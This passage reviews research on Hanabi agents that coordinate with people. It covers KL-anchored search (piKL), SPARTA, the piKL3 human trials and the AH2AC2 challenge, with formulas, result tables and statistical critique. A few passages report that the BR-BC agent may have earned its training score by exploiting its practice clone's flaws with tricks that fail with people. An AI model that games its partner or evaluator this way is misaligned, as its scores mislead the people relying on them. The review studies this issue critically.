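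- **Stag hunt.** Two agents could gather plants safely or hunt a stag together for more points. Ordinary self-play never learned to hunt. With a moderate number of records from hunters, it often did.

The recorded players in all three tasks were trained programs, and each group followed a single stable convention, which the method relies on. Hu and colleagues object that the method may be unable to model partners of widely differing skill from a large pool of mixed games, such as Board Game Arena's.

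*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) goes further than the theorem, stating that starting self-play from a model trained on such records can only make the desired convention more likely. But that start was not enough in Hanabi, where Dizdarević and colleagues began self-play from a model trained to copy human play and then did nothing further to keep it close to human play. The resulting agents were weak, incompatible with people's conventions, or both.

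## How can an agent improve on human play and stay close to it?

A clone of human play repeats common human mistakes, but if it then trains only for score, it drifts away from human conventions. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) proposed a compromise called piKL in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. The agent estimates how well each possible move would turn out and weighs that against how likely a person would be to make it.

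### A price for leaving the anchor

Let τ(a) be the probability that the anchor policy, here the clone, gives to action a in the current position. Let Q(a) be the average final score after that action. The agent chooses its own probabilities π(a) to maximise

F(π) = Σₐ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σₐ π(a) · log[π(a)/τ(a)].

The first sum is the average value of the agent's choice. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from τ, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. λ is the number of points subtracted for each unit of divergence.

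The best policy multiplies each anchor probability by a factor that grows with the action's value:

π*(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ_b τ(b) · exp(Q(b)/λ).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and rearrange:

Q(a) = λ · log[π*(a)/τ(a)] + λ · log Z.

Putting this into F cancels the anchor and leaves

F(π) = λ · log Z − λ · Σₐ π(a) · log[π(a)/π*(a)].

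The first term doesn't depend on π. The second subtracts λ times the divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only if π = π*. So π* is the only policy that maximizes F.

A very large λ makes the agent reproduce the anchor, and a λ close to zero makes it simply maximise its score. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the rule becomes the softmax from off-belief learning, with λ as the temperature.

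The formula also limits how far the agent can diverge from the anchor. Copying the anchor incurs no penalty, so the agent departs from it only if the gain in average value at least equals the penalty. The divergence therefore can't exceed that gain divided by λ. Jacob and colleagues prove a related bound for games in which players move simultaneously.

Cooperative players seldom need to be unpredictable, so Jacob and colleagues also tried a greedy variant, which always takes the action with the highest

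Q(a) + λ · log τ(a).

### Three moves and three values of λ

Suppose people choose three moves with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the moves lead to average scores of 18, 19 and 20, so the most popular move is the worst.

| λ | First move | Second move | Third move | Average score | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 18.55 | First |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 19.06 | Second |
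| 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 | 20.00 | Third |

At λ = 10, a difference of one point hardly matters. The greedy agent would choose the second move over the first only if the second were worth more than the first by over 10 · log 2, or about 6.9 points.

Now suppose the first move would lose the team's last life, so that it scores 0 instead of 18. At λ = 10, the move's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.18, and the greedy agent switches to the second move. Strong anchoring therefore corrects large mistakes but not small ones, since the agent still prefers the more common of the two safe moves even though the other is worth a point more.

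### Where the values come from

In Hanabi, a player has to estimate Q without seeing their own hand. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, handle this with a method called SPARTA. It starts from a *blueprint*, a complete policy that the players have agreed on beforehand. One player searches for improvements while the other keeps to the blueprint. On each turn, the searching player does the following:

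1. List every hand they might hold, with its probability. Rule out any hand that contradicts a hint, or that would have led the partner to act differently under the blueprint.
2. Draw a hand from the list, try one of the legal actions, and simulate the rest of the game with both players following the blueprint.
3. Repeat this many times for each action. The average result is the action's Q.
4. Take the action with the highest Q, but keep to the blueprint if the gain is 0.05 points or less.

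Lerer and colleagues prove that this cannot lower the average score, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of simulations grows. Applied to the self-play agent SAD, it raised the score from 24.08 to 24.53. But it is slow. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021) report in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* that it takes about four seconds per move on five processor cores and a graphics card.

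The proof assumes that the partner follows the blueprint. If both players search independently, each interprets the other's moves as blueprint moves when they may not be. Lerer and colleagues solved this by having each player reproduce the other's search exactly, down to the random numbers, which raised the score to 24.61. This solution doesn't work with a human partner, because an agent can't reproduce a person's thinking exactly.

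Facebook AI (2019) called it completely safe to assume that partners keep to the blueprint, because nobody in Hanabi wants to deceive a teammate. That is reasonable for programs one team built to work together, but a stranger who never agreed to a blueprint can break the assumption without meaning to deceive.

SPARTA's exact list of hands causes another problem with people. If a person makes a move that the blueprint would never make, the player rules out every hand and has none left to search over. In *Learned Belief Search*, Jacob and colleagues therefore replaced the list with a learned belief model, which can suggest plausible hands even after an unexpected move. The model is like the one in off-belief learning, a technique from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021).

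Learned Belief Search also saves time by simulating only the next few moves and estimating the rest. With 16 simulated moves, it scored 24.48 in 47 seconds per game, while SPARTA scored 24.52 in 215 seconds with the same blueprint. Letting both players search lowered the score to 24.34, as the theory suggests.

### Why search alone drifts from human play

With a clone as the blueprint, search can improve on human play without an anchor, but it often chooses moves that people wouldn't. One reason is that many moves have nearly equal values, so small errors in the estimates can determine which one it picks. Jacob and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations per move, or about 500 for each action when 20 are legal. Going by the standard error they report, the clone's self-play scores have a standard deviation of about six points. Early in a game, an average over 500 simulations could therefore easily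 be off by 0.3 points. Unregularised search still picks the move with the highest average, even if people almost never make it.

In the simulations, the clone may also happen to respond well to a strange hint that would mislead a person, the same weakness that BR-BC can exploit during training. The penalty discourages such hints because the clone would seldom give them.

### What the anchor did in Hanabi

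Jacob and colleagues tested this with a clone trained on human games from Board Game Arena. They measured how often each version's preferred move matched the person's in 4,000 games that the clone had not trained on. They also had two copies of each version play another 4,000 games together under strict scoring. The agents always took their preferred move in one set of games and sampled moves according to their probabilities in the other.

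| λ | Human moves matched | Score with preferred moves | Score with random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no anchor) | 25.30% | 19.98 | 20.23 |
| 0.5 | 56.04% | 23.72 | 23.11 |
| 1 | 60.22% | 23.39 | 22.60 |
| 2 | 62.44% | 22.93 | 21.63 |
| 5 | 63.50% | 22.36 | 18.65 |
| 10 | 63.68% | 21.98 | 15.23 |
| Clone without search | 63.63% | 19.72 | 8.81 |

At λ = 10, the agent matched human moves as often as the clone did and scored 2.26 points more when it took its preferred moves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* gives the highest accuracy, 63.71%, at λ = 20. The gains in accuracy over the clone are smaller than the standard error of about 0.18 percentage points, so the safe conclusion is that search made the agent stronger without making it less human-like by this measure.

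The last column shows how much damage rare mistakes do. A clone that draws its moves at random averages 8.81, far below the 15.88 of the people it learned from, because it occasionally makes a move that loses the game. Anchored search makes those moves less likely but doesn't eliminate them. Consistent with this, Jacob and colleagues saw when they looked through the games that the agent kept the clone's signals and was particularly good at not losing the last life.

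A little anchoring also raised the score. When both players searched without an anchor, they averaged 19.98, barely more than the clone. With λ = 0.5 they averaged 23.72. The likely reason is that each player interprets the other's moves as if the clone had made them, which is badly wrong unless both stay close to the clone. When only one player searched, without an anchor, and the other followed the clone, they averaged 22.78.

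None of these games included a person. The accuracy test also used only positions that people had reached, so it can't show how human-like the agent remains once its own moves have led to new positions. With a match rate of 64%, more than a third of the agent's moves differed from the human ones. Many of those may still be understandable to a partner, but the test can't separate them from moves that would mislead.

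### Chess and Go

The evidence that search can improve predictions of human moves is stronger in chess and Go. Programs such as AlphaZero play these games with *tree search*, which looks several moves ahead and mostly explores moves to which a policy network gives high probability. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) showed in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that this search approximately maximises value minus a KL penalty for departing from the network's policy. AlphaZero's network learns from self-play, but if the network learns from human play instead, the same penalty anchors the search to human play.

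For chess, Jacob and colleagues used three existing Maia models, each of which copies players in one rating band on the website Lichess. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. The table compares each model alone with the same model plus search at its best setting. The search simulated only 50 lines of play per move.

| Players predicted | Model alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
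| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The standard errors are about 0.1 points, so most of these gains are much larger than chance would explain. The search agents also won more than 85% of their games against the models without search. The benefit disappeared when the anchor was too weak, and at the weakest setting, accuracy for the 1900-rated players fell to 52.4%.

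In chess, search improved the match to human moves most for the strongest players, and a weaker pull toward the human policy worked best for them. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan further ahead and care more about small differences in value, so a model that also plans resembles them more closely. The Hanabi results may show the same pattern. In games that scored at least 20, anchored search matched 67.54% of moves and the clone 67.39%, a slightly larger gap than across all games. Jacob and colleagues consider this only mildly suggestive, because games selected by final score also differ in other ways.

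Predicting people's moves well matters less in chess than in Hanabi, where a partner has to interpret each move. The chess and Go results therefore support piKL as a model of skilled people, but are only indirect evidence that it makes a good teammate.

### Two directions of the penalty

KL divergence isn't symmetrical, and the piKL rule uses the divergence of the agent's policy π from the anchor τ, which averages log[π(a)/τ(a)] over the agent's own choices. The rule therefore penalizes the agent heavily for doing what people almost never do, but only lightly for dropping some of the things they do. If people make a mistake 10% of the time, an agent that never makes it and otherwise copies them has a divergence of only −log 0.9, or about 0.11.

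Tree search implicitly uses the reverse, which averages log[τ(a)/π(a)] over the anchor's choices. An agent that completely drops something people sometimes do then faces an infinite penalty. Grill and colleagues derive the solution as

π(a) = λ · τ(a)/(c − Q(a)),

where c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three moves in the earlier example, at λ = 0.1, this gives 0.03, 0.03 and 0.94. The piKL rule gives the first move a probability of about one in 80 million. The reversed penalty thus preserves the range of human behaviour, including its mistakes, while piKL can abandon a bad habit almost entirely.

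This difference matters most when the agent draws its moves at random. Jacob and colleagues chose the direction of their penalty because it made the mathematics and programming easier, and found that using some reasonable penalty mattered more than its exact form.

### Building the penalty into training

Search improves only the current move and takes time on every turn. An agent can instead train with the penalty, which lets it play quickly afterwards and plan several moves together.

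*Q-learning* is a form of reinforcement learning that gradually improves estimates of each action's value. After a move a takes the player from history h to h′ and brings reward r, the usual update moves Q(h, a) towards r plus the value of the best next action. The anchored version changes how the agent selects that next action:

Q(h, a) ← r + γ · Q(h′, a*), where a* maximises Q(h′, b) + λ · log τ(b | h′) over all actions b.

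The factor γ can make later points count slightly less. The penalty affects which action the agent expects to take next, but it isn't subtracted from the value, so Q still measures points in the game.

Hu and colleagues use this update in piKL3, their 2022 human-anchored agent, with λ = 0.1. At that setting the penalty mainly decides between actions of nearly equal value. Suppose an odd hint is worth 0.3 points more than a normal one because the clone responds well to it, but people give the odd hint 0.1% of the time and the normal one 30%. The penalty gives the normal hint an advantage of 0.1 · log 300, or about 0.57 points, so the agent doesn't learn to give the odd one. If the odd hint were worth a full point more, the agent would still learn to give it.

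*Policy-gradient* methods such as PPO adjust the action probabilities directly and can include the KL divergence as a penalty at each position the agent visits. Hu and Sadigh (2023) set out the penalty for both kinds of training in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, although their anchor comes from a language model instead of human games. They also mention subtracting λ · log[π(a)/τ(a)] from the reward, which gives the agent a reason to avoid both unusual moves and positions that would require them later.

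### Errors the anchor passes on

An anchored agent inherits human errors in two ways. At a high λ, it keeps any popular mistake that loses only a few points. Lowering λ corrects more of these mistakes, but the simulations that estimate Q still assume that both players will keep playing like the clone. If the clone wouldn't act on a subtle expert signal, sending that signal looks worthless, even with a partner who would understand it. piKL3 repeats the process with a stronger player in the simulations, which can reduce this problem.

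Choosing λ is also difficult because it depends on the scale of the scores. λ = 10 is reasonable in Hanabi, where values can range from −25 to 25, but would overwhelm every difference in a game worth a single point. Even within Hanabi, the best λ depends on the aim. Self-play scores were highest at λ = 0.5, the smallest positive value tested, while the match with human moves was best at λ = 20. Neither test shows which λ suits a human partner. In tree search, the anchor also weakens as the number of simulations grows, so a program with more thinking time becomes less human-like unless someone adjusts λ.

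The anchor is least informative in positions unlike any in the records, where the clone's small probabilities may be little more than noise. If one such probability is ten times another, the greedy rule at λ = 10 gives the difference the same weight as 23 points, almost the maximum score in Hanabi, and even at λ = 1 the same weight as 2.3 points. Only more human games from similar positions would make these probabilities reliable, and Hu and colleagues say that piKL3's main limitation is that it needs large amounts of human data.

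## Do people score more with an agent anchored to human play?

The first piKL experiments in Hanabi had no human players. In 2022, Hu and colleagues paired people with piKL3, an agent that uses the piKL rule at three stages, in two trials. They compared it with a plain BR-BC agent and, in the first trial, with human experts.

### Three stages, three settings of λ

| Stage | λ | Stays close to | Produces |
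|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating players of different strengths | Around 1, 2, 5 or 10 | The clone of human games | Model players |
| Training a partner for them | 0.1 | The clone of human games | A trained agent |
| Searching during play | 2 | The trained agent | The moves people see |

The first stage produces stronger practice partners than a plain clone. Hu and colleagues had two simulated players search for better moves while staying close to the clone, and recorded 250,000 of their games. Before each game, the program drew a separate λ for each player from one of four bell curves, centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10. Players with a lower λ corrected more of the clone's mistakes. Generating the games took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors.

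The researchers then trained a new network to imitate these games. An extra input indicates which of the four curves λ came from, so they could adjust the network's strength. Playing with a copy of itself, the network scores 21.81 at the λ = 10 setting and 22.66 at λ = 1, compared with 19.72 for the plain clone. The new network could in principle be used in the simulations for another round, but one round was enough in Hanabi.

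These model players vary less in strength than you would expect from the range of λ. Even at the weakest setting, they score about six points more than the human games' average of 15.88. Part of that difference arises because the model players always choose the most likely move, but probably none of them plays like a beginner.

In the second stage, an agent is trained by reinforcement learning to play with the model players, whose strength setting changes at random from game to game. When several moves are about equally good, a small penalty (λ = 0.1) makes the agent favour those that humans commonly play. The trained agent averages 22.99 points with the weakest model players and 23.34 with the strongest. Many more rounds of the first stage at the same low λ would produce the same policy, so the second stage mainly saves computing time.

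The third stage protects against disastrous moves. Games with strangers often reach positions that never came up in training, where the agent's choices can be arbitrarily bad. On each turn, piKL3 therefore runs 5,000 simulations from hands it might hold. The trained agent plays one seat, and a model player of unspecified strength plays the other because the partner's skill is unknown.

A λ of 2 is high enough that the search keeps most of the trained agent's choices. Suppose the agent gives its favourite move 100 times the probability of some other move. Under the greedy version of the piKL rule, the search switches to the other move only if it is worth at least about 9.2 more points (2 · log 100). Losing the last life late in a game loses that many points, but giving a slightly inefficient hint does not.

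The BR-BC agent trained with the plain clone and used neither the penalty nor the search. It still learned from the same human games, so the trials compare two ways of using human records and can't show how much worse an agent would do without them.

### Fifty-six strangers

For the first trial, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through Reddit, the Board Game Arena forum, social media advertisements and two Discord channels for Hanabi enthusiasts. Each tester played one game with piKL3, one with BR-BC and one with a human expert, in random order and without a warm-up. The experts came from a Discord group and had each played for more than 500 hours.

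To hide who was who, the researchers gave every player a random username and disabled chat. Both agents also paused before moving, usually for longer when several moves looked about equally good, so that their speed wouldn't give them away.

The table gives the average scores under strict scoring. Testers rated their own skill.

| Testers | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
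| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Human experts were the best partners for other experts and the worst for almost everyone else. Most games evidently ended either at zero or above 20, so the number of lost games behind this result can be roughly estimated from the averages and standard errors. By this estimate, about 20 of 56 games were lost with human experts and about 13 with each agent. The remaining games averaged around 22 points with all three kinds of partner.

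The experts' low average therefore seems to come almost entirely from games that ended on the third lost life. That apparently happened in about ten games out of 17 with beginners, and probably never with other experts. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts are predictable to one another because their community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. A beginner who doesn't know these conventions may well play a card that the expert only meant to protect.

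The agents may have suited ordinary players better because their training data came from Board Game Arena, where fewer experts play. The experts also faced some disadvantages that had little to do with their skill. According to Hu and colleagues, advanced players don't much favour the standard two-player game, and many play mostly with people they know. The researchers paid the experts for their time and gave testers a gift card for finishing, so nobody earned more by scoring more.

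Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperforms human experts as a partner for strangers. Its lead is 2.64 points, but the standard errors are 1.28 for piKL3 and 1.47 for the experts. If the two sets of games were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large between equally good partners nearly one time in five. The same testers played with both, so comparing each tester's scores with the two partners might be more conclusive, but they report only group averages. A safer conclusion is that the agents were at least roughly as good as human experts for this mixture of players, and probably better for beginners.

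The trial doesn't show that people score more with either agent. Over 56 games, piKL3 scored 25 more points in total than BR-BC, the score of one perfect game. Twenty of those points came from a single newcomer. Without the two newcomers, piKL3 leads by five points over 54 games.

BR-BC did slightly better with beginners and intermediate players, perhaps because the plain clone it trained with resembles them more than piKL3's stronger model players do. With expert testers, piKL3 scored 2.36 points higher, but most of that lead may come from a single game, since the figures fit two lost games out of 14 with piKL3 and three with BR-BC.

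### Experts, game after game

Hu and colleagues expected piKL3 to suit experts better, because it had trained with stronger players and could use search in unfamiliar positions. To test this, they ran a second trial in which experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games in total, starting with one chosen at random. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned 60 cents per point, or 15 dollars for a perfect game.

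| | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 111 | 113 |
| Average score | 21.21 | 22.23 |
| Perfect games | 22.52% | 31.86% |

The percentages correspond to 25 perfect games with BR-BC and 36 with piKL3. Hu and colleagues argue that a one-point gain near the top of the scale is a larger improvement than it looks. In their experience, training an agent from scratch to 20 points takes about as long as improving it from 20 to 21.

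They report p-values of 0.097 for the average score and 0.058 for perfect games, and call both results strongly suggestive. These values match one-sided tests, which check only whether piKL3 is better. One-sided tests are defensible here because the researchers had predicted the direction of the difference. Two-sided tests on the same figures give about 0.19 and 0.11.

The calculations also seem to treat every game as independent. Each expert played at most 20 games, so at least 12 took part, and each probably contributed many games. If one or two of them scored unusually well with one agent, the true uncertainty is larger than the p-values suggest. Alternating the agents partly solves this problem, because a strong expert raises both averages.

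If the real difference is one point and scores vary as much as they did here, a larger trial would need about 500 games with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a conventional two-sided test.

The second trial also measured something different from the first, because an expert who has played five games with an agent can learn its habits. A high score may therefore mean that the agent is easy to get used to. Experts scored about three points more with piKL3 in this trial than expert testers had when they first played with it, and over four points more with BR-BC. The rise may be due to practice, payment by the point, knowing that the partner was a program, or luck in the 14 earlier games. The published results average all the games, so they don't show whether scores rose as the experts learned.

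Only experts played repeatedly, so the trials don't show whether a beginner would learn to work with either agent, or whether BR-BC would keep its small lead among intermediate players.

### What happened to the 23 points?

Hu and colleagues suspected that BR-BC scored 23.19 points with its training clone partly by exploiting the clone's flaws. Its results with people give some support to that suspicion.

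Experts play far better than the clone, so BR-BC should have scored more with them if it had simply learned to play well in a way people understand. Instead it averaged 16.93 with expert testers playing with it for the first time and 21.21 with experts who played with it repeatedly. Some of its points with the clone may have come from tricks that worked with the clone but not with people. But experts also use conventions that are rare on Board Game Arena, which would lower an agent's score even if it had learned no such tricks.

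piKL3 held up better in the repeated games. Before the play-time search, its trained agent averages about 23.2 points across the four kinds of model player. The finished agent scored 22.23 with experts, so it fell about one point short of its training score, while BR-BC fell two points short.

With the 56 mixed testers, both agents scored about six points less than in training. The penalty, the stronger practice partners and the search together barely narrowed that gap. Weak testers account for some of it, because no partner can prevent every mistake, but a training score of 23 still predicted very poorly how either agent would do with a stranger.

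### Which part of piKL3 helped?

piKL3 differs from BR-BC in its practice partners, in the penalty during training and in the search during play. Hu and colleagues did not have the budget to test these separately with people. If piKL3 really is better with experts, the penalty for leaving human play may deserve none of the credit, since practice with stronger partners or the search could have been enough.

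Testing two more versions of the agent would help separate the effects of the search and the penalty. BR-BC with the play-time search added would show how many games the search saves. An agent trained with the model players but without the penalty would show whether the penalty, set at λ = 0.1, prevents moves that confuse people. Building these versions would require no new human records, but testing each would take hundreds more games with people.

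The plain BR-BC agent's result may matter more to anyone deciding whether human records are useful. The agent needs a clone of human play and ordinary reinforcement learning, and in the first trial it did about as well as an agent that took far more computing to build.

### Why did no grounded agent take part?

Hu and colleagues decided not to include agents that learn without human games. They wrote that the comparison would be unfair because such agents score around 16 points with a similar but slightly stronger clone, while piKL3 and BR-BC score around 23. They also mentioned their limited budget.

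The score of 16 comes from agents that make inferences about their partners. Purely grounded play (level 1) scored only 13.56 with Clone Bot in the 2021 tests by Hu and colleagues. A k-level variant by Cui and colleagues, which trains with a mix of all lower levels, reached 14.59.

A more serious problem with comparing 16 and 23 is that BR-BC scored 23.19 with the same clone it had trained with, whereas the off-belief agents had never trained with Clone Bot. The figure for piKL3 is even less comparable because it comes from games with the model players, not with a plain clone of human play.

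Both of Hu and colleagues' agents scored about six points lower with a mixed group of human strangers than with their training partners. An off-belief agent has no such training advantage when it plays with Clone Bot. It could still score below 16 with people, for instance if beginners misread its hints more often than Clone Bot does, but there is less reason to expect a large fall, so the seven-point gap is probably larger than the difference would be with people.

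An off-belief agent's score also depends heavily on which imitation of human play it is paired with. Level 4 averages 16.76 with Clone Bot but 21.04 with the human proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues, who used stronger players' games and trained their proxies further. The difference comes entirely or almost entirely from the test partner.

Whether the comparison is fair also depends on its purpose. If the aim is to compare training methods, it favours an agent that has learned from 240,000 human games. But someone choosing a partner for people wants to know which agent they will do better with, however it was built. Human records are expensive, so it would be useful to know how many points they add, even if the anchored agent is sure to win.

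Hu and colleagues may well have been right that people would score more with their agents than with off-belief agents. Their agents could learn common human habits, such as predictable discards, that off-belief agents don't pick up. But the researchers never tested that prediction with people.

### An earlier contest that came close

A 2021 contest, held a year before the piKL3 paper, came closest to a direct comparison. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory invited its staff to build Hanabi agents to play with people (Kantack, 2021, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*). Twenty-one people each played two games with seven agents, whose names the organisers concealed. Kantack's agent, Cyclone, won with an average score of 16.5. An agent that the paper lists as SAD "off-belief" scored about four points less.

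Cyclone chooses moves by adding up 12 factors, such as the chance that a card is playable, each multiplied by a weight. For example, a card might be certainly safe to discard and have a 50% chance of being playable. If a safe discard has a weight of 0.1 and a successful play has a weight of 1, discarding is worth 0.1 and playing 0.5, so the agent plays the card.

Kantack first adjusted the weights to match 376 of his own decisions, and the best version chose the same move 64.2% of the time. He then kept that version fixed and searched for the weights that scored highest when playing with it, which makes Cyclone a small best response to a clone of one person.

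Cyclone didn't simply copy him. Compared with a version trained in self-play, it singled out unplayable cards less often when it gave hints, but was also less likely to treat a card its partner had singled out as playable. Kantack attributes the second difference to people singling out unplayable cards more often. Cyclone also discarded more readily than the clone, which he thinks left its human partner fewer difficult discards. An agent that trains only with copies of itself isn't rewarded for adapting to human partners in these ways.

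The contest appears to favour human data, but the evidence is weak. SAD and off-belief learning are different methods, and although Kantack cites the off-belief paper, he doesn't give a level for the agent. This matters because a four-point lead over purely grounded play would mean something different from a four-point lead over level 4. Kantack was also reporting on his own agent, Cyclone, and chose its 12 factors with advice from intermediate players. Some of these factors describe human conventions directly, so Cyclone's lead may not come from the recorded decisions.

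The number of games is uncertain too. Twenty-one people playing two games each would make 42 games per agent, but Kantack gives at least 49 for each agent in his comparison. A news article from Johns Hopkins APL (2022) gives 40 for the laboratory's own agents. It also reports that moves from 10,000 online players later made Cyclone significantly better at playing with people, but gives no scores.

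### Still no direct test

No later trial seems to have tested an agent anchored to human play and an off-belief agent with the same people. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had no access to piKL3, and Fukushima and colleagues mention no trial with both kinds of agent in their 2026 review of earlier work.

Comparing average scores across the existing trials can't replace a direct test, because the trials were run differently. The 2025 study used partial scoring and had mostly new players play several games with each agent, while Hu and colleagues' first trial used strict scoring and had more experienced testers play single games.

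A direct test would be feasible, since trained off-belief agents are public and a BR-BC agent needs no search during play. The test should include off-belief agents at level 1 and at a higher level, because with only one we could not tell whether any shortfall came from grounding itself or from the inferences built on it. If scores varied as much as they did among Hu and colleagues' mixed testers, about 350 games with each agent would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. Dealing the same decks to each agent, as the Other-Play trial did, would reduce the number of games needed.

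## How much human data does it take to beat a grounded agent?

Agents that had learned from 240,000 human games scored about 23 points with their own training partners, while off-belief agents scored about 16 with a clone they had never practised with. In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues set up a fairer contest, the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, in which all agents play with the same human proxies. Entrants are given fewer than 2,000 human games to learn from for each number of players.

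In the organisers' two-player results, an off-belief agent that had seen no human games beat every entrant that kept to the limit on human data. An agent with access to about a hundred times that much data beat the off-belief agent by 1.5 points. The off-belief agent was level 4, which makes inferences about its partner, so the contest tests a hierarchy built on grounded play. No purely grounded (level 1) agent took part.

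### One run with hidden partners

The organisers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from Hanab Live, all by players who follow the H-Group's conventions. They trained two proxies for each number of players and kept the proxies and most of the games private. Entrants receive 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games. The organisers trained their own entries on 1,000 games of each kind and used the rest to choose between versions.

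Entrants register in advance and get a key for a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies. The proxies stay on the organisers' server, and an agent sees only what a player in its seat could see. These rules stop entrants from training with the proxies until they find tricks that work on them. In an optional second part, agents predict people's moves in games that the organisers have never released. The organisers' blog post on the challenge (AH2AC2) says they limited the data to encourage methods that need little of it.

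### From clone to proxy

Each proxy began as a clone of human play. It then played with copies of itself for five billion steps, while training reduced the loss

L = (1 − λ) · L_play + λ · Σₐ τ(a) · log[τ(a)/π(a)].

L_play is the ordinary self-play loss, which falls as the team scores more. The sum is the KL divergence between the clone's probabilities τ and the proxy's probabilities π. Here λ lies between 0 and 1, and the two-player proxies used 0.3 and 0.2.

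The divergence runs in the opposite direction from piKL's, so it penalises the proxy for leaving out moves that people make. This suits a proxy for people, which should reproduce their weaknesses too. However, a proxy that always plays its most likely move will still never make the rare ones.

Dizdarević and colleagues tested the effect of λ separately, starting from a clone that matched 67.4% of human moves. The last two columns come from 5,000 games that each agent played with a copy of itself.

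| λ | Human moves matched | Perfect games | Zero-score games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 27.0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 36.4% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 31.3% | 0.06% |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 23.3% | 2.3% |

With λ at 0 or 0.01, the agents never scored zero when playing with copies of themselves, but they did badly with the clone they had started from. A very weak anchor evidently doesn't stop an agent from drifting away from human play over such long training. With λ at 0.2, the agent matched human moves only four percentage points less often than the clone did, and it had the highest number of perfect games.

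The same training raised the two-player proxies' scores with copies of themselves by three to four points, to 22.55 and 22.97. Almost all the gain came from preventing lost games. The clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of their games, while the proxies scored zero in 0.1% or less. The proxies match 63% of human moves, compared with about 67% for the clones. The three-player proxies gained about 15 points because the three-player clones had lost most of their games. Their accuracy fell further, from 51% to 44%.

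### The scores

The table gives average scores with the proxies, leaving out the language models that also took part.

| Agent | Human games for training | Two players | Two players, median | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 | – |
| BR-BC | 1,000 | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 |
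| Anchored self-play | 1,000 | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 |
| Clone | 1,000 | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 |
| BR-BC, full data | Full collection | 22.59 | 23 | 18.80 |
| Proxies with each other | Full collection | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 |

Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent to play well with a large, varied group of self-play agents. Here the group consisted of 36 agents, each saved at four stages of training, for a total of 144. Anchored self-play trains an agent the same way as the proxies, but starts from a clone trained on only 1,000 games.

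Luck with the deal can't easily explain level 4's lead of 1.6 points over BR-BC. Even if scores varied by six points from game to game, the standard error of the difference would be under 0.3. But the table includes only one trained agent for each method. The organisers trained three BR-BC agents and entered the one that best predicted human moves in the validation games. This is a strange way to choose a partner, because BR-BC agents predict people very badly and still play well with the proxies. One of the other two might have scored noticeably higher or lower.

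The value of 1,000 human games depends greatly on how an agent uses them. In two-player games, BR-BC scores almost seven points more than anchored self-play with the same data. An anchored agent has to stay close to the clone's moves, and a clone trained on 1,000 games gets many of them wrong. A BR-BC agent practises with the clone but doesn't have to play like it.

With three players the order reverses, and anchored self-play beats BR-BC by about two points. Some of BR-BC's three-player practice games include two weak clones, and it probably loses these games so often that it learns little from them.

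### Somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000

BR-BC's score rises by 3.2 points between 1,000 games and the full collection, going from below level 4's score to above it. If every tenfold increase in data added the same number of points, each would add about 1.6, and BR-BC would match level 4 at roughly 10,000 games.

This estimate comes from a straight line through only two points, so the gain could come mostly from the first few thousand games or mostly from the last fifty thousand. Dizdarević and colleagues list training settings for a version of the challenge with 5,000 games but report no results for it. On the straight line, BR-BC would score about 20.5 with 5,000 games, half a point below level 4. The estimate also applies only to BR-BC as they built it, and a method that uses game records more efficiently would need fewer of them.

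### One agent, two imitated humans

Level 4 scored 21.04 points with the proxies and 16.76 with Clone Bot, and most of that gap seems to come from lost games. With Clone Bot, it lost about a quarter of its games and averaged about 21.5 points in the rest. If it also averaged 21.5 points in the games it didn't lose with the proxies, it lost only about 2% of its games with them.

Clone Bot made most of the fatal mistakes, apparently because it plays badly in positions that human partners seldom create. The proxies probably handle such positions better because they were trained for billions of steps beyond the human records, with a reward for keeping the team alive.

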